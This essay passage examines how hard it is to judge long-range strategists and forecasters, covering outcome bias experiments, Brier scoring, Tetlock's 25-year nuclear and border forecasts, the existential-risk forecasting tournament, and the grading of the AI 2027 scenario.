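In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). They gave the same decision an average of 0.85 when he lived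 and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, a good outcome added 0.70 to the rating.

That may understate the effect, because each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings differed between the two outcomes by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient had decided, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations.

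In a medical case, readers might suspect that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran a third experiment with gambles and told the 40 participants that a fair roulette wheel decided every result. In one case, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, participants learned what the gamble would have paid, and rated his decision at 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

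The participants in that last case could see the counterfactual, and it misled them. Someone who could rerun the 1980s once with Osirak standing would have a similar problem. They would know how one alternative history went, but they would need to know how often such histories go well to judge the decision.

In Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both. A red card won each of them $20 and a black card won nothing. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In two of the conditions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first, then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck holds few reds, than after a red one. But the students trusted the classmate more after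 the worse decision. When the classmate had won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

Outcomes are still some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which using them is reasonable. When someone judging a decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result may indicate that the decision-maker ignored a warning. And in a series of similar decisions, the results are evidence about the odds. Outsiders seldom see the intelligence reports behind a foreign policy, so a failed invasion is some evidence that the planners reasoned badly. The strength of that evidence depends on how often good planners fail and bad ones succeed.

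### How many plans it would take

Suppose that good strategists succeed in 60 per cent of their plans and ordinary ones in 50 per cent. You think it equally likely that a certain strategist is good or ordinary, and then one of their plans succeeds. The probability that they are good becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.545,

or about 55 per cent. If the plan had failed, the probability would have dropped to 0.20 / 0.45, or about 44 per cent. Either way, you know only slightly more than you did before.

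A longer record helps, but slowly. Suppose you want a test that an ordinary strategist passes only 5 per cent of the time and a good one passes 80 per cent of the time. The test counts successes over *n* independent plans and sets a pass mark. Over *n* plans, luck makes a strategist's success rate vary around its true value with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate. That is 0.500/√*n* for the ordinary strategist and 0.490/√*n* for the good one. To keep ordinary strategists out, the pass mark must be 1.645 standard deviations above 50 per cent. To let enough good ones in, it must be 0.842 standard deviations below 60 per cent. Both distances have to fit into the gap of 0.10 between the two rates:

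0.10 = (1.645 × 0.500 + 0.842 × 0.490) / √*n*

This gives √*n* ≈ 12.35 and *n* ≈ 152.5, so the test needs about 153 plans. The pass mark is about 87 successes. An ordinary strategist would average 76 or 77 and a good one about 92.

At one plan a decade, 153 plans take 1,530 years. A person with a forty-year career finishes four. If all four succeed, the probability that the person is a good strategist rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, the highest it can reach in that career. Only 13 per cent of good strategists would succeed with all four.

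Even odds that a strategist is good are also a generous starting assumption. Suppose only 100 in every 1,000 strategists are good. On average, about 13 of the 100 good ones and 56 of the 900 ordinary ones will have a perfect record after four plans, so fewer than one in five strategists with perfect records are good. Historians and business writers pay far more attention to people with perfect records than to everyone else.

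The number of plans needed depends heavily on the assumed gap in success rates. If good strategists succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the same formula would give only about 15 plans, which would still take 150 years. But the calculation treats plans as independent, and a single war or financial crisis can make several of a government's plans fail at once. It also assumes that all strategists attempt equally hard tasks. If the best strategists are given the hardest cases, their success rate may be no better than anyone else's.

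One way to shorten the wait is to pool results from many governments. If 153 governments followed the same method for a decade, their results could test the method, although not any individual strategist. But the governments would face different opponents with different resources, and would probably disagree about what following the method meant. Another way to shorten the wait is to break a plan into many smaller forecasts with earlier dates and score those.

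A single outcome can also be strong evidence if one of the explanations makes it very unlikely. Suppose a competent plan leads to total collapse 1 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of plan were equally likely at the start, one collapse makes the odds 20 to 1 in favour of incompetence, a probability of about 95 per cent. The 60 and 50 per cent strategists are hard to tell apart because they would often produce the same results. A strategist who commits to a bold prediction is easier to check than one who says things will probably improve.

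### When experience makes a good judge

Experienced strategists may feel that they can recognise a good plan without a statistical test. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such a feeling deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professional intuition fails, and Klein had spent much of his studying how it succeeds. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions.

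The first is an environment with what they call high validity, meaning stable relationships between noticeable signs and what happens next. The second is a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with fast, clear feedback. Fire commanders usually have both, because a burning building gives signs before it collapses and a commander finds out within minutes whether a judgement was right. Klein found that commanders usually considered a single option, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed to work. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could likewise detect dangerous infections before blood tests did.

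Confidence does not make up for the lack of these conditions. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasts are made in an environment with close to zero validity. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. Yet they list warfare, along with poker, as uncertain but highly valid, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. The two classifications are consistent if "warfare" means conducting battles and campaigns, where officers see the results of many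 similar decisions. Deciding which wars to fight and what to do with a victory looks more like political forecasting.

Kahneman and Klein observe that most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, and can't easily tell where the boundary lies. An intelligence analyst may receive plenty of feedback on short-term judgements about a conflict and become justly confident in them. The danger is that this confidence carries over to long-term judgements, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. A general promoted from commanding a division to advising on national policy is in much the same position.

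Fast feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself. Strategists can also bring about what they predict. A government that suspects a neighbour of hostile plans may build up its forces on the border. If the neighbour responds by doing the same, the government may take this as proof that its suspicion was right.

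Kahneman and Klein may be too quick to blame the environment. They infer that long-term political forecasting is impossible from the consistent failure of experts to do it better than untrained newspaper readers. But by their own second condition, people who rarely find out whether they were right would fail to learn even if there were plenty of signs to notice. The experts' failure shows that experience hasn't taught them the skill, but it doesn't prove that there is no skill to learn.

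### Is there much skill to find?

The 2026 essay *Playing in the dark* argues that shaping history has low "skill expression", meaning that differences in skill have little effect on the results. It compares this with poker, where a strong professional's advantage over a merely competent player is around 5 per cent of the money wagered, and luck outweighs that advantage over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. The essay considers making the arrival of powerful AI go well to be harder than poker, because humanity goes through it only once, the surprises are bigger, and many of the problems are political disputes with no technical solution.

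The essay cites the Vietnam War as evidence. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, brought in talented young analysts known as the Whiz Kids, who managed what they could count, such as casualties, air sorties and kill ratios. The numbers improved, but the United States lost the war. The essay concludes that people working on AI should largely ignore how things seem to be going and spread their efforts over many different bets, including some that look unpromising, as start-up investors do.

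The warning about metrics is a good one, because a planner without a true measure of progress is likely to settle for whatever is available. But *Playing in the dark* also takes Vietnam to show that putting brilliant technical people into government is overrated. This judges a method by one bad outcome, which the rest of the essay argues nobody should do. The main argument also has a gap. If results can't reveal how much skill people have, they can't show that the differences in skill are small, since large differences could also go undetected.

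In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a reason to think that the differences really are small. They argue that large human systems are chaotic, so nobody, however clever, can predict them beyond some horizon. Predicting further ahead at first takes more skill and data, but past the horizon the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence would therefore bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy but keep helping in engineering, where people can evaluate a piece of work on its own merits.

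Barak and Edelman apply this to a company run by an AI. An AI adviser recommends one decision at a time and explains how each would improve something the managers can measure, such as market share, whereas an AI chief executive follows a long strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen for reasons spread over thousands of possible continuations. The managers could benefit from that strategy only by following it blindly to the end. They doubt that boards would agree to this, and see little evidence that such strategies would work in a world less orderly than chess.

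For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, although the executives earned about three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this to suggest that jobs with long horizons depend less on intelligence. But in the same data, the average for chief executives rises with firm size, from 5.8 in the smallest group to 6.2 and then 6.7. The scores don't settle how much skill there is in strategy, because this rise could mean that intelligence helps more with bigger decisions, or only that large firms prefer to hire clever people.

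The main objection to Barak and Edelman is that a strategist only needs to predict slightly further ahead than the opponent. A small advantage in prediction can decide a great deal when an invasion depends on it. In June 1944, Allied meteorologists forecast a brief improvement in the weather over the English Channel. German forecasters expected conditions to stay too rough for a landing, and Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, had gone home for his wife's birthday.

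Small advantages can also accumulate. A player who wins each round 55 per cent of the time will win a best-of-101 contest about 84 per cent of the time, if the rounds are independent. The final score would be fairly good evidence of who was better. Real wars and markets seldom have a hundred independent rounds, because whoever loses an early one often enters the next with fewer soldiers or less money. Early luck then matters more, which makes the final result weaker evidence of skill.

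The objection fails beyond the horizon, where nobody has an advantage to exploit. But strategists rarely have to commit to a fixed plan for thirty years. They can look a few months ahead, act, and look again. Chaos harms plans that depend on a precise sequence of distant events more than plans that leave room for correction. Corrections also make a plan harder to check, because after enough of them it is unclear which plan the outcome should count for or against.

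A small difference in skill can thus matter a great deal and remain nearly impossible to observe.

### Borrowed reputations

When people can't tell who is good at strategy, they tend to trust those who have shown they are good at something else. Neel Nanda studies how neural networks work internally, but after his talks people ask him whether his research will really help to make AI safe, or whether anything matters unless every laboratory takes safety seriously. He thinks they take his answers far too seriously. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, he attributes the difference between research and strategy mainly to feedback. He can often learn from experiments that he is wrong, but he finds it hard to know whether what he says about the long term is nonsense. He suspects that some researchers thrive on quick feedback and do much worse without it, forming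 bad opinions about strategy and never seeing evidence that would make them change their minds.

Strategy also requires knowledge that a research career doesn't provide. Nanda's examples include whether governments will launch a Manhattan Project for AI and how much companies will pay to make their systems safer. He still counts a strong research record as some evidence of good strategic judgement. He considers repeated groundbreaking work better evidence, though more of the ability to pursue ambitious goals than of the ability to choose the right ones.

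He recommends learning many people's views well enough to argue for them, then forming an overall picture. This guards against trusting one impressive person too much. But he says people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most, so the overall picture may rest on fewer independent judgements than it seems.

The lack of feedback also protects people who would rather not face any. Someone whose goal is thirty years away can dismiss every disappointment as irrelevant, and some people in AI safety worry that this is common in their own field. They suspect that many who appear to be steering the long-term future are using distant goals to avoid feedback, and think more of them should take on humbler work whose results they would have to face. Dai agrees that almost nobody plans competently over long horizons, but he would like people to do more of it, tentatively, and build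 up methods over time as philosophers have. He doubts that civilisation could become good at such planning if everyone stopped.

Judging long-range planners by short-term results would risk repeating the mistake of the Whiz Kids. Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision turns out badly, it may help to reanalyse it from the decision-maker's position at the time. For a strategy that took decades, this is possible only if someone recorded at the start what the planners knew, what they expected to happen and by when, and which alternatives they had rejected.

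## How long-range forecasts have fared against events

A record made at the start of a strategy usually contains forecasts, and people can score many of these forecasts years before the strategy succeeds or fails. A plan to contain a rival might assume that the rival's oil revenue will fall within three years, or that its main ally will stay neutral for five. A few researchers have collected forecasts like these and compared them with events, in one case after 25 years.

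### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to something that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave 90 per cent to something that didn't scores 0.81. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50 per cent to everything.

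On average, forecasters do best under this rule by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70 per cent. Someone who says 70 per cent can expect a score of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21,

while someone who says 50 per cent gets 0.25 whatever happens. The better forecaster is ahead by 0.04 on average, but luck easily hides a gap of that size. If the event happens, the person who said 70 per cent wins by 0.16, and if it doesn't, that person loses by 0.24. The gap on a single question therefore has a standard deviation of 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.1833. Averaging over *n* independent questions shrinks this to 0.1833/√*n*, known as the standard error. A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors, which here means

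0.04 = 2 × 0.1833 / √*n*

This gives √*n* ≈ 9.17 and *n* ≈ 84. The two people in the example also differ greatly in skill, since one knows the odds on every question and the other knows nothing. If the true chance were 60 per cent each time, the same calculation would give 384 questions.

Even so, 84 forecasts are much easier to collect than 153 plans, because one person can make that many forecasts in an afternoon. As with plans, it is hard to find 84 that are independent of each other.

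The Brier score combines two skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, so a calibrated forecaster's 70 per cent events happen about 70 per cent of the time. Refinement is skill at separating the events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose 20 out of 100 possible coups take place. A forecaster who said 20 per cent for every country is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which embassy to evacuate, and scores 0.16. Another said 80 per cent for 20 countries, of which 16 had coups, and 5 per cent for the other 80, of which 4 did. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.07. In general,

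Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *x*ₖ)² + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ*x*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ)

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *n*ₖ is how many times the forecaster gave the probability *f*ₖ, and *x*ₖ is the share of those events that happened. The sum on the left measures calibration and the sum on the right measures refinement. Both are better when lower.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

An experiment to test whether long-range forecasting works would take at least ten years, so Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked up forecasts made decades ago instead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he learned little of value from them.

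Many of the old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others are precise, but the facts needed to check them are missing. A forecast from 1967 was that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15.

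Even a forecast that can be checked may reveal little about the forecaster. Most of the forecasts Muehlhauser saw gave no probability, or only a word like "likely", so he couldn't assess calibration. They also usually lacked a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show how hard the questions had been. A forecaster can build an excellent record by predicting only what everybody expects. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their work. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the teams and funders behind the most famous exercises never checked the forecasts.

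He had two further reasons for caution. If one method did beat another, it was hard to know why without a randomised comparison. The people who made the old forecasts also had different training from his colleagues and answered different questions. He commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts to get around some of these problems, but found its results hard to learn from too.

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast, and they judged about 45 per cent accurate. They rated cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives among the worst.

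Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. He cites their shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which they offered as even bets, give or take a factor of five. The upper limit for that list was therefore odds of 5 to 1, or 83 per cent, so the main hundred must have seemed more likely than that. If Kahn and Wiener had put 90 per cent on each of the hundred, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50 per cent on each.

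Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, judges futurists more kindly in his 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. He was answering people who dismiss all long-range forecasts on the grounds that past ones did badly. His evidence was the record of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

The two verdicts can be reconciled, because a person can choose well among possible futures and still be far too confident. The arrival of 45 of Kahn and Wiener's innovations shows foresight if informed people in 1967 would have expected 20, but not if they would have expected 60. Nobody asked those people what they expected, so the record suggests that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident but can't show whether they predicted better than their contemporaries. Karnofsky needs only the weaker claim that the past gives no reason to stop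 trying.

Long-range forecasting may also work better for some kinds of questions than for others. Kahn and Wiener themselves thought that large, slow trends were much easier to project than sequences of unique events, and that city planners could usefully look further ahead than diplomats. If they were right, a poor record on one kind of question is weak evidence about forecasts of another kind.

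### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for showing how poorly political experts forecast, asked some of them, almost as a sideline, to forecast 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts could be checked in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares them with what happened.

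Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one test explosion as proof. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some were specialists in the subject and the rest well-educated generalists. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

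Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simple baselines. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every country the rate at which change actually occurred over the period. This second baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The Brier scores were as follows.

| Topic and horizon | No change | True rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
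| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both baselines at 10 and 25 years, and beat the generalists throughout. Almost all of their advantage over the generalists was in refinement. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to the rest, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998,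 and North Korea did so in 2006.

On borders, both groups beat the baselines, but expertise did not improve accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the engineering of a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession. Accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. If that trend continued, the border forecasts would be no better than 50–50 guesses soon after fifty years.

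These results count against Kahneman and Klein's view that the environment of long-term political forecasts has close to zero validity, but they are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status during the period. The statistical tests treat each country at each horizon as a separate case, but North Korea's decision to test a bomb settled several cases at once, so the 84 questions are far from independent. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

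The specialists' success depended partly on how history happened to go. It held up in a test that imagined Iran getting the bomb, but not in one that imagined a nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists in proliferation had put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the generalists had put it at 13 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

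The absence of nuclear war doesn't show that the specialists were right about the risk. If the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose war breaks out after one forecaster said 1 per cent and another said 10 per cent. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3. The harsher penalty discourages forecasters from rounding a small risk down to zero, but it doesn't make up for the lack of wars to test their forecasts against.

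### A tournament about catastrophe

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some reaching to 2100. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about humanity's long-run chances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve.

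Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the results AI systems achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which are benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across the four results, the average probability was 25 per cent for the experts and 10 per cent for the superforecasters.

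The experts' better forecasts on the four questions are close to a single piece of evidence, because all four turned out as they did mostly for the same reason, that language models improved faster than people expected. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green technology. For example, the experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

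Individual forecasters were clearly more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

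Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate. Short-run skill may still help with long-run judgement, since nobody knows yet whose view of the risk was right. The 38 questions may also be too few to tell the participants apart, as even the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. But for now, a good record on near-term questions gives anyone looking for a good strategist little help in choosing between an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe high and one who puts it low. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

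Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in about 2054. AI appears to have done so in September 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic.

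### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superhuman systems. It is based on trends, expert comments and tabletop exercises, among other things, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Most of the story takes place at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down.

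Nobody can give a scenario like this a Brier score, because it describes one course of events without assigning probabilities. A detailed scenario is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Kahn and Wiener pointed out that a projection can be more likely than any alternative and still have less than one chance in a hundred of coming true. Similarly, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but their median estimates were later.

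*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both helped write the scenario, compares the actual pace of change with the pace the scenario predicted. If a quantity has moved half as far as predicted by a given date, its pace is 50 per cent. They put overall progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. The scenario also forecast annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

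Most of the descriptive predictions also held up. Computer-using agents arrived but struggled to find users, while coding agents began to change how programmers work. The authors had imagined OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors, but later judged the real lead among the top American companies to be zero to two months. A reader asked which company they thought was in the lead, but doubted that the question still made sense when each was ahead at something different.

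The figure of 65 per cent depends on the method of averaging. Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged within categories first, because 7 of their 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. For the length of coding task that AI can complete, progress was 104 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against the April 2025 model, but 66 per cent when measured against the graph published from it, which contained an error.

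The scenario predicted that in 2026 AI would nearly double the speed of AI research and the leading company would reach $55 billion in annual revenue. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may come from their dropping some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow. They called the section on early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", very accurate. The section on the middle of the year was less accurate. In it the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a top priority, but they had seen no sign of this.

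The latest assessment, from 10 November 2026, covers only AI's contribution to research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If these figures are right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In August this measure had been further behind the scenario than most of the others. Part of the swing may be real, but METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, wide enough to change the comparison substantially. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that these undermine the main conclusions.

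Their forecasts have moved just as quickly. In August Lifland thought his old median for a superhuman coder, 2030, looked better than the late 2028 date from the team's earlier model. By November he and his co-authors all expected a more advanced milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Readers can't yet check either forecast against events. It is easier to hold the team to the scenario, because its text doesn't change.

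So far, the people with the most to gain from a good grade have done most of the grading, and outsiders have broadly agreed with them. After one year, an independent *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 14 of 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Calling a prediction "on track" before its date is itself a forecast, so only the 14 confirmed predictions are settled. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period and notes that it was too cautious on revenue, forecasting $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. For the overall pace, he relies on the authors' own figure. The most persuasive assessment may be that of forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the team's models in 2025 and predicted slower progress. They had found the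 scenario far-fetched, but a year later they thought many of its details were alarmingly close to reality.

Kokotajlo had also written an earlier forecast, in 2021, of the years to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history. That praise comes from a co-author of AI 2027. The earlier forecast's success is also part of why people paid attention to the later scenario, and many less successful forecasts from 2021 have probably been forgotten. Two good scenarios from one person are still better evidence than one, especially as most forecasters erred in the opposite direction.

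All these grades are for dated predictions, such as a benchmark score, a sum of money or an event by a certain month. The scenario also implies that an AI race between companies and countries leads to disaster, and that slowing down at a particular moment could avoid it. No grade so far bears on either of these strategic claims. The two endings diverge only in late 2027, and the world can follow at most one of them, so nobody will see whether the other would have gone as described.

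The graded predictions closest to strategy are about how governments respond to AI, and their record is mixed. China did not consolidate its projects on the predicted schedule, while relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies were, according to the tracker, developing about a year earlier than predicted. A forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly by extending trends and still misjudge how a rival government will respond.

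### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Governments and investors, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. The standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast is a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money until it does. A warning that an epidemic will kill 100,000 people is self-defeating if it persuades so many people to stay at home that only 10,000 die.

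Forecasters can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose the chance of a famine is 60 per cent if nobody says anything, and every 10 points of published probability bring enough aid to lower it by 5. A forecaster who publishes 60 per cent reduces the chance to 30, and so turns out to have been too gloomy. One who publishes 30 brings less aid and leaves the chance at 45. The only figure that remains true after people have read it is 40 per cent, since

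0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40.

There may be no forecast that stays accurate once people act on it. If donors act only on forecasts above 50 per cent, and their help cuts the risk from 60 to 10 per cent, then any forecast above 50 leads to a risk of 10, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 60. In the case of the bank, two different forecasts may be accurate. A prediction that it will probably fail and a prediction that it will probably survive can each come true if enough depositors believe it. The forecaster will earn a good Brier score either way, so the score measures influence as much as foresight.

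An opponent may read a strategist's published forecasts. If a government publishes a forecast that a rival won't defend an island, the rival may send troops there. Keeping the forecast secret avoids this, but then outsiders can't score it until the archives are opened.

*AI 2027* was meant to be accurate, but its authors also hoped to start a debate about how to steer towards a better future. By 2026 they were trying to change the outcome directly. AI Futures Project published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July and proposals for slowing the leading American developers in August, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. If governments act on this advice and superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027 or soon after, a scorekeeper would record a miss, although the authors might consider it the scenario's greatest success. The scenario could also help bring about the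 close race with China that it describes, if a government reads it and decides to speed up AI development.

Since August the authors have stated that their forecasts describe what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This separates their view of the technology from guesses about politics, and it protects them from blame if their warning leads people to slow development. But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds, so if governments slow AI down, nobody will find out whether the dates were right.

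## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

A government that adopts a thirty-year strategy needs some idea of whether the strategy is sound well before the thirty years are up. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the final outcome, all of which people can observe or produce sooner. The value of each substitute depends on how closely it is connected to that outcome.

### Early indicators

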